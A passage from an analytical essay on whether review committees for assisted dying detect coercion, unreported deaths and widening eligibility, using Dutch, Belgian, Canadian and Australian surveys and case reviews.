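The RTE gives no count, so "regularly" could mean dozens of cases or many hundreds. In response, it asked the programme that trains nearly all the consultants to remind them, and raised the matter in its own presentations to them. A compulsory question on the consultant's form would do more and should prevent most of the missing records, but it would not show how well the consultant used the time alone with the patient.

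Even a skilled consultant may learn little in one conversation. The widow may want to protect her son, and she will depend on him again as soon as the consultant leaves. Drawing on three decades as a psychiatrist, Wilson Jones (2026) argues in *“Assisted dying” and the psychiatric reality of death* that coercion tends to emerge when a patient has known and trusted a clinician over time. A consultant must be independent of the patient, so she usually lacks that trust. The patient's own doctor is more likely to have it, but he may be attached to a plan he helped make.

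### Two dementia cases from Ontario

The Office of the Chief Coroner's *Navigating MAiD with Persons with Dementia* (2025) describes six more selected cases, and committee members again disagreed about them. In one case, the private interview took place and was well documented.

Mr 6D was in his eighties and had lived with Alzheimer's disease for about ten years. He scored 9 out of 30 on a common cognitive test. After a stay in hospital, he could not go home because his carer had health problems, so staff planned to move him to long-term care. A week before the move, he developed an abdominal infection and delirium, and he asked to go home to begin the assessment for an assisted death. The practitioner saw him apart from his family and wrote down some of his answers word for word, then asked the family for their views and concluded that the request fitted his long-standing values. He died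 within two weeks of being found eligible.

Some committee members thought the practitioners should have treated the delirium first. Some also noticed that the request came just as his main carer could no longer cope, and a few doubted that the request was voluntary. A private interview could do little to remove this doubt, because losing his home could affect him even when he was alone with the interviewer. But the timing does not prove pressure, since a man who had always dreaded institutional care might well ask to die when he was about to enter it.

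In the other case, the record was poor. Mrs 6F was in her late eighties and had moderately advanced dementia. While she was in hospital, a relative told staff that she had expressed a wish to die, and the staff referred her for assisted dying. An adviser who met her thought it inappropriate, given her condition, to help her complete a written request. After talking to a practitioner, Mrs 6F chose to move to long-term care instead. About four months after the move, a relative started a new referral. The practitioner assessed her in a single meeting, with a relative present, and recorded none of her words. Her signature was illegible, so a member of the practitioner's staff signed for her. When asked for consent on the day she died, she repeated the question and squeezed the practitioner's hand, and the practitioner accepted this as consent.

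Some members saw an opportunity for undue influence, and some pointed out that a person can repeat a question without understanding it. A few took her earlier choice of long-term care as a sign that she could make a rational decision. The committee could establish that the file lacked enough evidence of a free and informed request, but not that the relative had pressured her. She may have been trying for months to say that she wanted to die, and relied on the relative because she had difficulty speaking.

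### What the available figures measure

The most common figure in this debate is the share of patients who mention being a burden. In the Commons committee's hearings, the MP Naz Shah said that between 35% and 59% of people gave it as a reason in Oregon, Canada, Western Australia and Washington. The Assisted Dying Review Panel's advisers put the figure for Oregon at 46.6% of all assisted deaths from 1998 to 2024, but they describe being a burden as an end-of-life concern rather than a reason. The difference matters because a patient can have several concerns at once. In Ontario, patients with dementia were more likely than other patients to report feeling like a burden, but they were also more likely to report a loss of dignity and a loss of independence.

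These percentages therefore do not show how many patients would have chosen to live if they had not felt like a burden. Nor do they show that the feeling made no difference, as Sam Ahmedzai, a retired professor of palliative medicine who supports legalisation, told the Commons committee. Many people with advanced disease feel like a burden but never ask for an assisted death. To learn how much the feeling contributes, researchers would have to compare these people with similar patients who do ask. They should preferably make the comparison more than once, because the feeling fluctuates.

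Depression is a related worry because it can strengthen a wish to die. Wilson Jones, who opposed the bill for England and Wales, cites a study of 92 terminally ill cancer patients in palliative care. Of those with major depression, 47% had a strong desire for a hastened death, compared with 12% of the others. But only about fifteen of the patients were depressed, and the percentages imply that roughly seven of them had the strong desire, as did about nine patients without depression. Depression would explain a good part of the wish to die in this group, but probably less than half. The patients had also not applied for assisted dying, and people who apply may differ from them.

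A psychiatrist could help to tell these cases apart, but practitioners in Ontario rarely consult one. In 2023 and 2024 they consulted one to determine eligibility in 7 of 103 assisted deaths for dementia, or 6.8%. Among other patients whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, the rate was 0.9%. However, of the 235 people with a dementia diagnosis who had an assisted death in 2023, 22.1% had seen a psychiatrist in the preceding year, but a psychiatrist who treats a patient's low mood may never consider whether the patient was pressured into asking to die.

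Professor Owen, who works with patients over 65, told the Commons committee that about a fifth of the people he sees are depressed, though he warned that people who seek assisted dying may not be typical of them. He was more concerned about how pressure and impairment combine. A patient may have a cognitive problem too mild for a diagnosis and strong loyalty to a relative who means no harm. Each makes the other worse, and together they can reduce her ability to decide. English judges who handle disputes about mental capacity recognise this pattern and struggle with it. Researchers have not yet produced a method for it that ordinary assessors could learn from a manual.

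Assessors may not even agree on whether a patient has capacity. Wilson Jones, who gave second opinions on capacity for over twenty years, reports that senior clinicians often reverse a junior doctor's finding that a patient has it. She gives no rate, and doctors presumably ask for second opinions mainly in doubtful cases, so we cannot estimate from her account how often two assessors would disagree about a typical applicant. But it suggests that one confident finding of capacity in a file, or two from assessors of similar experience, is weaker evidence than it appears.

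### The case that coercion is very rare

Many clinicians who provide assisted dying consider these fears unfounded. *Doctors tell assisted dying committee* (2025), published by Humanists UK, which campaigns for legalisation, reports the evidence of two American doctors. Ryan Spielvogel, who directs assisted dying services in California, said he had helped many people through the process and had never seen even a suspected case of coercion. He and his colleagues send the family out of the room and question patients closely about their reasons. He thought patients could not easily deceive them because "people are just not that good as actors". Jessica Kaan, the medical director of an organisation in Washington State, said she had not seen a case either.

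Both doctors said that families more often pressure patients against an assisted death than towards one. Relatives who are not ready to lose the patient argue with her or obstruct her, even though she is ready to die. Ahmedzai had heard the same from other jurisdictions. He also told MPs that he had never seen a case of coercion taken to the police or prosecuted.

Australia relies on several institutional checks to detect and deter pressure on patients. White's *The Australian experience of safeguarding in assisted dying* explains that two doctors must independently assess whether the choice is voluntary and free of external pressure. Some states require another opinion if there is doubt, and every state requires a final request, after which the first doctor confirms eligibility again. Doctors must complete government-approved training and score at least 90% on its test. The training covers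 speaking to the person alone and exploring their motives. Independent witnesses attend the request, and inducing someone to choose assisted dying is a crime. An oversight body then examines every case. White reports that no state has approved an ineligible person, and that some eligible patients struggle to get through the assessment because it is so rigorous.

This evidence deserves more weight than a low count of breaches found in paperwork, because the American doctors questioned living patients in private and were looking for pressure. If relatives often threatened patients into asking for an assisted death, some of those patients would surely have told a doctor.

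### What "no cases found" can show

As with the Dutch breaches, a count of zero means little unless one knows the sensitivity of the check. But it does set an upper limit on how common coercion could be. Suppose that doctors question a number of similar patients and notice no coercion. With 95% confidence, the highest rate that fits this result is roughly:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ (number of patients × sensitivity)

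If the doctors questioned 300 patients, found no coercion, and would have noticed every case, coercion probably affects no more than 1% of such patients. If they would have noticed only one case in twenty, the limit rises to 20%. Questioning 10,000 patients at the same detection rate would lower it to 0.6%, so a large number of interviews can make up for weak detection as long as the doctors would notice some cases.

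Sensitivity surely differs between the kinds of pressure. It may be fairly high for threats, because a frightened patient has a reason to speak and can do so in the private interview. The doctors' long experience is therefore good evidence that threats are rare. Their experience is much weaker evidence about a patient who has given in to her son's complaints and now regards the decision as her own, since she has nothing to report. A doctor who does not count feeling like a burden or lacking decent care as coercion could meet patients in these situations every week and still truthfully report that he has never seen coercion.

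The absence of prosecutions is even weaker evidence. The police can act only if someone suspects a crime and reports it, and the patient, who was best placed to do so, is dead. White's claim that no state has approved an ineligible person also depends on what assessors and oversight bodies could detect.

Spielvogel's remark about acting suggests a way to measure sensitivity. Trainers could have actors play patients, some of them hiding pressure from a relative, and count how many of those the assessors identify. Jersey's draft plans already include role-play in practitioner training. Doctors who reach Australia's pass mark have learned the course material, but they may not be able to recognise a pressured patient. Actors would make an imperfect test because they are not really under pressure from a relative, but even a rough estimate would make the doctors' testimony much easier to interpret.

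Doctors' reports of families opposing the patient's choice are also biased. A relative who objects has reason to tell the doctor, whereas one who wants the death to go ahead can stay quiet or appear supportive. Doctors will therefore see a larger share of the opposition than of the encouragement. Still, if doctors are right that most pressure is against assisted dying, some patients must give in to it. The Assisted Dying Review Panel's advisers give an example of a coercion offence that also covers inducing someone to withdraw a request. Reviews of completed deaths will miss patients who give in to this pressure, just as they miss those whose requests were wrongly refused.

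## How many assisted deaths are never reported?

Review committees see only the assisted deaths that doctors report, and official records cannot show how many go unreported. Researchers in the Netherlands and Belgium have estimated the number, starting from death certificates.

### How researchers count unreported deaths

Doctors often leave euthanasia off death certificates, so researchers survey doctors rather than count the certificates that mention it. A government office draws a random sample of all death certificates, and the doctor who signed each one receives a questionnaire about the death. The sample includes a larger share of the deaths in which assisted dying is likely, and the researchers correct for this afterwards. *Reporting of euthanasia in medical practice in Flanders, Belgium* (Smets, Bilsen and colleagues, 2010) describes a survey of deaths in 2007 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking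 part of Belgium. The survey sampled half of the cancer deaths but only an eighth of the deaths where medical assistance in dying was improbable. A lawyer acted as an intermediary between the doctors and the researchers so that nobody could trace an answer to a doctor or a patient.

The key questions avoid the word "euthanasia", which doctors understand in different ways. The researchers ask whether the patient died from a drug that a doctor gave, supplied or prescribed with the explicit purpose of hastening death, and whether the patient had explicitly asked for this. If the doctor answers yes to both, the researchers count the case as assisted dying, whatever the doctor would call it. They also ask which drugs were used, how much the drugs shortened the patient's life, whether the doctor reported the case and which term the doctor thinks fits best. They then use the sample to estimate the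 number of assisted deaths among all deaths, and compare that estimate with the number reported.

This method still relies on doctors' accounts of their own conduct. But the researchers choose which deaths to ask about, and a doctor can reveal an assisted death without recognising it as one. Answering anonymously also carries little legal risk. The survey misses an assisted death if the doctor lies about it or doesn't return the questionnaire.

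### The Dutch reporting rate

In the latest Dutch survey, of deaths in 2021, doctors returned 3,718 questionnaires, and 353 of them described an assisted death. After weighting, Van der Heide and colleagues estimated that there were 9,275 assisted deaths in the country that year. The review committees had received 7,666 reports, so the reporting rate was:

7,666 ÷ 9,275 = 0.83, or 83%

A reporting rate of 83% leaves about 1,600 deaths unreported. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 72% to 94%, so the number could be as low as 500 or as high as 3,000. The interval does not account for doctors who chose not to answer, and in 2021 only 29% responded, compared with 78% in 2015. The researchers attribute the drop to stricter privacy rules, a switch to an online questionnaire and the pandemic. They weighted the answers to match all Dutch deaths on characteristics such as age, but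 weighting cannot correct for doctors who did not respond because they wanted to keep a case secret. If doctors with unreported cases were less likely to respond, the true reporting rate is below 83%.

Earlier surveys asked the same key questions, so the results form a series:

| Year | Estimated assisted deaths | Reported deaths | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2,700 | 486 | 18% |
| 1995 | 3,600 | 1,466 | 41% |
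| 2001 | 3,800 | 2,054 | 54% |
| 2005 | 2,425 | 1,933 | 80% |
| 2010 | 4,050 | 3,136 | 77% |
| 2015 | 6,800 | 5,516 | 81% |
| 2021 | 9,275 | 7,666 | 83% |

The Dutch reporting rate rose from 54% in 2001 to 80% in 2005 because the estimated total number of assisted deaths fell by more than a third. Doctors reported slightly fewer deaths in 2005 than in 2001, even though the law had taken effect in 2002.

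The drugs that doctors used suggest that they did become more willing to report. In both 2001 and 2005, about three quarters of euthanasia cases involved muscle relaxants or barbiturates, the standard euthanasia drugs. That is roughly 2,800 deaths in 2001, well above the number reported that year, and 1,700 in 2005, slightly below the number reported. So many doctors must not have reported even clear cases in 2001, but by 2005 they seem to have reported nearly all of them. These figures are rough because each survey found only about 300 cases.

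The larger increase in reporting came before the law. The number of reports in the Netherlands more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2001, although euthanasia was still formally a crime. The country had introduced a reporting procedure in the early 1990s, and many doctors evidently came to trust it.

### Deaths that doctors do not call euthanasia

Belgium had no comparable period of open practice before its 2002 law. Five years later, Smets and colleagues estimated that Flanders had 1,040 cases a year and that doctors had reported 549 of them (52.8%). Both numbers come from the survey, because the official Belgian figures did not reliably separate Flanders from the rest of the country.

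Whether doctors reported a case depended heavily on what they called the act. Those who thought "euthanasia" was the best term had reported 93% of their cases, while those who preferred another term, such as symptom relief or palliative sedation, had reported 8%. Similarly, in the Dutch results for 2021, doctors had reported all 276 cases that they called euthanasia or assisted suicide, but only 4% of the 23 that they called symptom relief or sedation.

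Whether doctors label an act euthanasia is linked to the drug they use. In Flanders, doctors had used opioids such as morphine, or sedatives, in about nine in ten unreported cases but in fewer than one in twenty reported ones. The only use of a muscle relaxant at a deathbed is to end life, so a doctor who injects one can hardly mistake the act for anything else. But morphine also relieves pain, and many dying patients receive it anyway. If a patient in pain asks to die and the doctor raises the dose, the doctor may truthfully say in an anonymous survey that the purpose was to hasten death and still think of the act as ordinary care.

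Smets and colleagues suggest two further reasons for choosing morphine. A doctor may want to grant the patient's wish but be reluctant to perform euthanasia, and a gradual overdose feels less like killing than an injection does. Or the patient may be in so much pain that the legal procedure seems too slow. In either case, the doctor can avoid the procedure by regarding the overdose as pain relief, perhaps without admitting to herself that she is avoiding it.

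Doctors also met the legal requirements for care less often in the cases they did not report. The most striking difference was that 87.7% of unreported cases had a spoken request but no written one, compared with 17.6% of reported cases. These cases breached Belgian law, which requires a written request, but they were not killings without consent, because the researchers counted a death as euthanasia only if the patient had explicitly asked to die.

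Other differences are more worrying. Doctors had consulted another doctor in 55% of unreported cases, compared with 98% of reported ones. In 41% of unreported cases a nurse had given the drug without a doctor, which never happened in the reported cases.

This changes what a low number of breaches can mean. A committee can find a breach only if the doctor reports the case and the reviewers then notice the fault:

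share of all breaches found = share of breaches in reported cases × sensitivity of the review

In Flanders, about 430 of the unreported deaths and 100 of the reported ones lacked a written request. The Belgian commission therefore received more than half of all cases but less than a fifth of those without a written request, and even a perfect review of its files would have missed the rest. Its reports from those years described the cases it reviewed as lawful, so it apparently did not object to the roughly 100 it received either, unless the doctors surveyed had misremembered the paperwork.

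### How much of the gap depends on definitions

Some of these deaths may not have been assisted deaths. In about half of the unreported Flemish cases that involved opioids, the doctor said the dose was no higher than the patient's symptoms required. If so, the drug may not have shortened the patient's life, even if the doctor intended it to. Doctors can overestimate how quickly morphine kills.

Belgium's euthanasia commission (2024) distinguishes euthanasia from pain relief in the usual way, by what the doctor intended. A doctor who wanted both to relieve pain and to hasten death could describe the same injection as euthanasia in an anonymous survey and as pain relief to the commission, and no reviewer could show that either answer was false.

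Van der Heide and colleagues use the term "grey area" for cases in which the doctor's explicit purpose was to hasten death but the drugs were not the usual ones. Because of that purpose, they classified these cases as assisted dying, and in 2021 the cases made up 12% of all deaths classified that way. Leaving them out would reduce the estimated total to about 8,160 and raise the reporting rate to roughly 94%.

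A critic could equally argue for a wider definition. Hicks (2006), in *Physician-assisted suicide*, accused Dutch researchers of leaving out deaths from high doses of opioids even when the doctor had meant to cause death. The 2021 estimate does include such deaths if hastening death was the explicit purpose and the patient had asked for it. It excludes about 2,560 deaths in which hastening death was only part of the purpose of stronger pain relief. Adding all of them would lower the reporting rate to about 65%, which is too low because many of these patients had probably not asked to die. The survey's results do not show how many had.

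The Dutch reporting rate could reasonably be anything from about 70% to 94%, depending on which cases count as assisted deaths. This uncertainty affects the borderline cases much more than the clear ones. Doctors had reported 99% of the cases involving muscle relaxants or barbiturates. They had also reported every case in which they thought they had shortened the patient's life by more than four weeks, but only 57% of those in which they thought they had shortened it by less than a week. Dutch doctors are therefore not hiding the deaths of large numbers of patients who had months to live.

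These rates exclude deaths that doctors hastened without an explicit request, which are not assisted dying. In the Netherlands these made up 0.3% of deaths in 2021, or about 520, an estimate based on only nine observed cases. In Flanders the figure was 1.7% in 2013, according to *Recent Trends in Euthanasia and Other End-of-Life Practices in Belgium* (Chambaere, Vander Stichele and colleagues, 2015). This group can include patients whose request the doctor did not consider explicit and patients whose family had asked. The Flemish share was 3.2% in 1998, before legalisation, so the law does not seem to have encouraged the practice. But these deaths raise the most serious doubts about consent, and a system that relies on doctors to report euthanasia will rarely detect them.

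### What a better form could fix

Smets and colleagues asked doctors why they had not reported 64 of the Flemish cases. Doctors could give more than one reason:

| Reason for not reporting | Share of unreported cases |
|---|---|
| The doctor did not regard the act as euthanasia | 77% |
| Reporting was too much paperwork | 18% |
| The case might not have met all the legal requirements | 12% |
| Euthanasia is a private matter between doctor and patient | 9% |
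| Reporting could have legal consequences | 2% |

A shorter form would reduce the paperwork, but it would do little to persuade a doctor to report if she suspects that she broke the law, and nothing if she regards the matter as private. Fear of an inquiry may be more common than the table suggests, because "it was not euthanasia" is also the most comfortable answer for a doctor who wanted to avoid an inquiry. In the Dutch survey for 2021, doctors gave that reason in 20 of 22 unreported cases and admitted only once that they had not met the criteria.

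Better questions on the form would not reach the largest group, because a doctor who thinks she has relieved pain has no reason to open a form about euthanasia. *Reporting of euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in the Netherlands* (Buiting, van Delden and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Dutch replaced their form in 2002 with one that asks more precisely about the patient's suffering. The new form may have given the committees better files, but it cannot have prompted a report from anyone who did not think one was due.

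To reach these doctors, the authorities would have to ask about every death. They could put the survey's questions on the death certificate, so that each doctor had to state whether she had given a drug to hasten death. Doctors could then report the act without recognising it as euthanasia. But they would no longer be anonymous, and some who now admit that they meant to hasten death would presumably stop admitting it.

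Luc Deliens, one of the researchers behind the Flemish surveys, proposes that the second doctor and the pharmacist should also inform the commission, and that doctors should report requests as well as deaths. He made the proposal in an interview with VUB, the Brussels university where he is an emeritus professor. A second doctor could expose at most about half of the unreported cases, because the rest involved no second doctor. A pharmacist would notice an order for a muscle relaxant but probably not one for morphine. Having doctors report requests looks more promising, because the commission could then follow up unreported deaths that came soon after a request for euthanasia. But a request made in the last hours of a patient's life might still go unrecorded.

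In Oregon, a doctor reports the lethal drug when she prescribes it, and after the death the state asks her whether the patient died from taking it. A doctor can hardly confuse prescribing a fatal dose with relieving symptoms, so Oregon should miss few cases because of mislabelling. But the prescription records would not reveal a doctor who raised a morphine dose to hasten death, which would fall outside Oregon's assisted dying law.

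Advice before the death may do more to get cases reported than any form does. In the 2021 survey, Dutch doctors had reported all 258 cases in which they had called in a specially trained consultant. Doctors who intend to report are more likely to call a consultant, so this does not prove that the consultants caused the reporting. But a consultant can tell a doctor that what she is planning counts as euthanasia in time for her to follow the procedure.

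### Belgium without a survey

The newest Flemish survey covers deaths in the first half of 2013. Chambaere and colleagues found that euthanasia had risen from 1.9% of deaths in 2007 to 4.6%, and that doctors were following the legal steps more often. The share of cases with only a spoken request had fallen from 50% to 31%. They gave no reporting rate. In 2007, the share of cases in which doctors used muscle relaxants or barbiturates, 52%, nearly matched the reporting rate. By 2013 that share was 65%. If the two figures still matched, perhaps two thirds of cases were being reported to the commission, but this is a guess.

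Nobody has repeated the survey since. Deliens blames a lack of funding and says the department in charge of death certificates has refused to cooperate for more than ten years. He suspects that doctors in French-speaking Wallonia are especially reluctant to report. The Flemish surveys could not test this, and the low number of reports from Wallonia could equally mean that euthanasia is less common there.

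Studies of Belgian practice now have to rely on the official reports. Wels and Hamarat (2025), in *Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*, analysed all 33,580 valid reports and concluded that the safeguards appear effective, partly because the numbers had converged between regions and cases involving psychiatric and cognitive conditions had remained stable. These findings are useful, but they cover only reported deaths. The commission's files for 2007 would have looked just as orderly, although nearly half of the Flemish cases were missing from them.

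Researchers found those missing cases only because they had a list of deaths that did not depend on doctors' reports. Any duty to report one's own acts, including an AI developer's duty to report incidents, needs this kind of independent check. Belgian doctors reported 4,486 cases in 2025. The total number of assisted deaths could be about 5,400 if they reported as often as Dutch doctors did in 2021, or about 8,500 if they reported only as often as Flemish doctors did in 2007.

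## Does review keep eligibility criteria from widening?

Belgian doctors reported 236 assisted deaths in 2003 and 4,486 in 2025. Critics of assisted dying often take such a rise as a sign that a law meant for a few patients has come to cover many others. If the eligibility criteria did widen, whether review should have prevented it depends on how they widened.

### Four routes

A parliament can widen the eligibility criteria by passing a new law, as Belgium's did in 2014 when it removed the age limit. A court can strike down a criterion or interpret it more broadly. The body that reviews cases can reinterpret the law. In 2004, for example, the Belgian commission stated that assisted suicide falls within the legal definition of euthanasia, although the act does not explicitly mention it, according to *The legal relevance of a minor patient’s wish to die*. Finally, doctors can begin to grant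 requests they would once have refused, without any announcement or change to the wording of the law.

Review can be judged only on widening that comes from reinterpretation or changing practice, because a review committee applies the criteria set by parliament and the courts and cannot stop them from changing those criteria. Someone who thinks Belgium should not have extended eligibility to minors has a complaint against parliament, not the commission. Similarly, an AI company that changes a threshold in its own safety commitments has rewritten the rule, which is a different failure from ignoring it.

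Review is poorly placed to prevent eligibility criteria from widening through reinterpretation of the law or gradual changes in practice. A committee that has reinterpreted the law will approve later cases that fit its new reading. If practice changes slowly, each new case resembles those the committee approved last year, and a committee that judges one file at a time has no occasion to compare it with a case from ten years ago.

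### Why a rise in numbers is not enough

The number of reported cases is the product of four things:

reported cases = people who meet the criteria × share who ask × share of requests granted × reporting rate

All four can rise while the criteria stay the same. An ageing population contains more people with cancer or heart failure, and more of them may ask for assisted dying once they know they can. Doctors in Belgium and the Netherlands never have to grant a request, so they may become more willing to help patients who would always have qualified. The reporting rate can also rise, as it did in the Netherlands in the 1990s.

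Wels and Hamarat estimated that demographic change accounts for about a quarter of the Belgian increase up to 2023. After they adjusted for age, gender and region, the rate of reported euthanasia rose by about 10% a year until 2015 and 3% from 2016 to 2023. They think the early growth may reflect the time doctors and patients needed to get used to the law. But reported cases rose by another 31% between 2023 and 2025, which is far too fast for ageing to explain. The total is not enough to tell whether the rest of the increase came from awareness, willingness, better reporting or looser criteria, so one also has to look at who the patients were.

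### Belgian patients who were not near death

Belgian law has never required adult patients to be near death, although minors must be. If an adult's death is not expected in the foreseeable future, the doctor must wait at least a month and consult a second independent doctor, who must be a psychiatrist or a specialist in the patient's condition. Such patients made up 14.4% of reported cases in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 370 a year. The Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia counted 932 of them in 2024 and 1,117 in 2025, a quarter of that year's cases.

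More than half of the 1,117 patients had what the commission calls polypathology, a combination of chronic conditions that treatment cannot resolve. An 88-year-old with arthritis, failing eyesight and incontinence might fall into this category. Among all patients, including those near death, polypathology accounted for 29.6% of cases in 2025, compared with about 15% from 2002 to 2023. By contrast, the extension to minors required an act of parliament and has led to seven deaths in more than a decade.

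Raus, Vanderhaegen and Sterckx (2021), in *Euthanasia in Belgium*, argue that the use of euthanasia is widening in ways that can be ethically and legally problematic, partly because three safeguards often fail in practice: the eligibility criteria, the consultation of other doctors, and reporting to the commission. The law does not allow euthanasia for people who are merely tired of life, but according to a summary of their argument by the bioethics news site BioEdge (2026), a doctor can get round this by diagnosing polypathology, a combination of several conditions. The argument is plausible because most very old people have several chronic conditions, so a doctor will have little trouble finding the diagnoses for one who is tired of life. The doctor must then judge whether the patient's suffering results from those conditions, and a reviewer who reads only the form can hardly check that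 judgment.

The commission approved every case reported in 2025. According to the FCCEE figures, it asked for clarification about the procedure or the essential requirements in 138 cases and accepted every explanation. In 259 of the 1,117 cases where the patient was not near death, the second doctor consulted was a general practitioner. The law requires a psychiatrist or a specialist in the condition, so the commission must sometimes be counting a general practitioner as the specialist. That may be sensible for polypathology, which has no specialty. But if most of the 259 patients had polypathology, accepting general practitioners relaxed the additional check for the fastest-growing group.

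The figure of 1,117 also depends on how doctors understand "foreseeable". *Trends in assisted dying among patients with psychiatric disorders and dementia* (Wels and Hamarat, 2025) explains that the commission counts death as not foreseeable if it is at least twelve months away. Not all doctors follow this definition. For *How does regulation influence euthanasia practice in Belgium?*, Archer, Willmott and colleagues (2025) interviewed fourteen doctors and six nurses, nearly all from Flanders. Those who used a time limit most often chose three months, especially in palliative care and oncology, while others used six or twelve. Some relied instead on the number of recent hospital stays or on the diagnosis.

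A patient with eight months to live is therefore near death to a doctor who uses a twelve-month cutoff, but not to one who uses three months. The doctor who uses three months must consult a second specialist and wait a month, which gives the patient more protection, and the case is counted as a patient who was not near death. If many doctors switched from twelve months to three, that count would rise even though the patients were the same. No one has shown that this happened, and it could hardly explain the growth in polypathology, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the trend as a direct measure of widening.

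### What the Belgian interviews answer

Archer and colleagues present their interviews partly as a reply to Raus and colleagues. The doctors and nurses agreed that the commission could not detect an unreported case or a false report, but said they complied anyway and thought it important to do so. The mistakes they admitted, such as forgetting the one-month wait, were unintentional. Archer and colleagues conclude that weak oversight does not automatically lead doctors to neglect their duties.

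This is a fair answer to the charge that doctors evade the rules, although people who evade them are unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it. It does not answer the charge that eligibility criteria widen, because a conscientious doctor can widen a criterion by interpreting it generously. The interviews show that the law leaves much room for this, since participants called its terms "vague" and "murky". Participants in *Key challenges in providing assisted dying in Belgium*, another interview study, also thought the broad criteria let a wide range of patients qualify.

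Every patient one doctor had assessed as an independent consultant went on to have euthanasia, including some whose suffering the doctor had not found unbearable or whose condition the doctor had not found incurable. The law allows this because the consultant's advice is not binding. A commission that saw such disagreements could learn where the eligibility criteria were widening, but the form contains only the reporting doctor's summary of the advice. A medical specialist said he could copy a favourable first sentence and leave out all the doubts that followed.

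Professional discretion can also make practice stricter than the law. Some participants wait six months when a request is based on a mental disorder, and many hospitals involve a palliative care team in every request. After prosecutors tried three doctors over a psychiatric case, which ended in acquittals in 2020, one general practitioner decided to seek a further opinion whenever a consultant disagreed. Because the law's terms are open to interpretation, practice can become either looser or stricter, and cases have to be examined to establish which has happened.

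### A Dutch directive and its readers

In the best-known Dutch dispute over a criterion, the review committee took the narrower view and the courts overruled it. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) describes the patient, a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. She signed a written request for euthanasia soon after her diagnosis in 2012, when she was still competent, and updated it in 2015. She wrote that she wanted euthanasia "when I think the time is right" and that she did not want to live in a nursing home for people with dementia, as her mother had for twelve years.

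By early 2016 the woman could no longer make the decision and had moved to a nursing home. She roamed the corridors day and night, hammered on doors until her hands hurt, and said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die. The doctor there spoke to her family and former general practitioner and consulted two independent doctors, who both agreed that the criteria were met. In April 2016 the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee and then ended her life without telling her what was about to happen. The woman sat up during the procedure, and her family held her down.

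The Dutch act allows a written directive to replace a spoken request if the patient was competent when writing it, but the review committee still found two breaches. The directive could mean that the woman wanted euthanasia when she was admitted to a nursing home, or at a moment she would choose herself, and she could no longer make that choice. The committee thought that, given this doubt, the doctor should not have proceeded. It also objected to the hidden sedative and thought the woman might have been resisting. A medical disciplinary court agreed that an ambiguous directive was not enough and gave the doctor a warning, the lightest measure available.

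In September 2019 a criminal court acquitted the doctor. It found that the directive was clear when read alongside the patient's conversations with her doctors and family. It also held that the law did not require the patient to confirm the request aloud, which she could not have done because she no longer understood what euthanasia was. The prosecution then asked the Supreme Court to clarify the law, and in April 2020 the court ruled that doctors should interpret a directive by what the patient intended, considering all relevant circumstances and not only the literal wording (Marijnissen, Chambaere and Oude Voshaar, 2022, *Euthanasia in Dementia*). That November the RTE revised its code of practice to leave room for interpreting a directive and to allow doctors to sedate patients beforehand if they are likely to become agitated.

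If this was widening, a court was responsible, and the committee had done what it could to prevent it. But arguably the committee had been stricter than the act, and the court restored what parliament had allowed in 2002. Few doctors use the permission. Before the trial, 220 doctors declared in a newspaper advertisement that they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it. Marijnissen and colleagues put euthanasia of patients with late-stage dementia who could no longer decide at two or three cases a year since 2011. Nearly all of those years came before the ruling, so the figure does not measure the ruling's effect.

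Practice changed much more for people with early dementia, without any court case. The first such patient in the Netherlands, in 2004, was a 65-year-old man who suffered mainly from knowing what lay ahead. The independent consultant did not accept that this suffering was unbearable and doubted his competence. The man's doctor went ahead only after consulting three more experts, and the committee approved. Doctors reported 49 cases of euthanasia for dementia in 2011 and 170 in 2020, most of them at an early stage.

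Marijnissen and colleagues attribute the growth to public awareness and doctors' greater willingness, since the law had not changed. They may well be right, but greater willingness could mean either that doctors overcame their reluctance to help patients who had always qualified, or that they came to regard milder suffering as unbearable. In 2019 the committees also relaxed their sorting rules for early dementia, which made it harder for them to notice the difference.

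### Canada after foreseeable death

Canada's 2016 law required that the patient's natural death be reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec court ruled this requirement unconstitutional in 2019, and parliament removed it in 2021. No reviewer could have prevented this change. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is still in the law, but it now determines which safeguards apply. Only a patient whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable needs the ninety-day assessment and input from someone with expertise in her condition.

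The new group, people whose deaths were not reasonably foreseeable, made up only 237 (2.5%) of the 9,602 people who had an assisted death in Ontario in 2023 and 2024, and its share barely changed between the two years. But this count depends on how assessors interpret "reasonably foreseeable". The Office of the Chief Coroner's *MAiD Death Review Committee (MDRC) Report* (2025) describes three deaths that raised questions about how to apply this phrase and the requirement of "an advanced state of irreversible decline in capability". Staff chose these cases, like those in the coroner's other reports, because they were difficult.

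The first patient was a woman in her sixties with obesity, diabetes, chronic pain and several related conditions. She was mostly housebound, had stopped her medication and refused all treatment and care. Her assessors wrote that her conditions might improve with treatment and that rehabilitation might reverse her decline. They still found her condition incurable and her decline irreversible, because she would not accept the help. For the same reason, among others, they judged her death reasonably foreseeable, so the ninety-day assessment period did not apply. Under federal guidance, people cannot make themselves eligible by refusing all or most interventions.

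The second was a man in his sixties with cerebral palsy, who lived in long-term care and was deeply lonely. He had almost stopped eating and drinking some weeks before his first assessment. The assessor initially told him he might qualify as someone whose death was not reasonably foreseeable. After several more visits, he was bedridden with failing kidneys, and she reclassified his death as foreseeable. She had not explained the difference between the two procedures because she did not want to influence his decision about food.

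The third man, in his seventies, had an essential tremor, which made his hands shake. He was grieving for his wife and did not think he had much to offer in a new relationship. He could still look after himself, though he needed both hands for some tasks. His assessors judged that his death was not foreseeable, so they followed the longer procedure. A neurologist confirmed that the tremor was incurable, and the man declined several treatments that might have reduced it.

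The committee disagreed about all three. Most members accepted that the woman's death was foreseeable, given the risk of falls and infections, but a few would have applied the term only to people with weeks or months to live. Some thought that the second man's decline should not count because he had caused it himself. Others replied that a competent patient may refuse food, and that an assessor should judge his condition as it is. Many clinicians on the committee doubted that a tremor was serious enough to qualify. Others pointed out that the man had lost weight, walked unsteadily and had nobody at home to help him.

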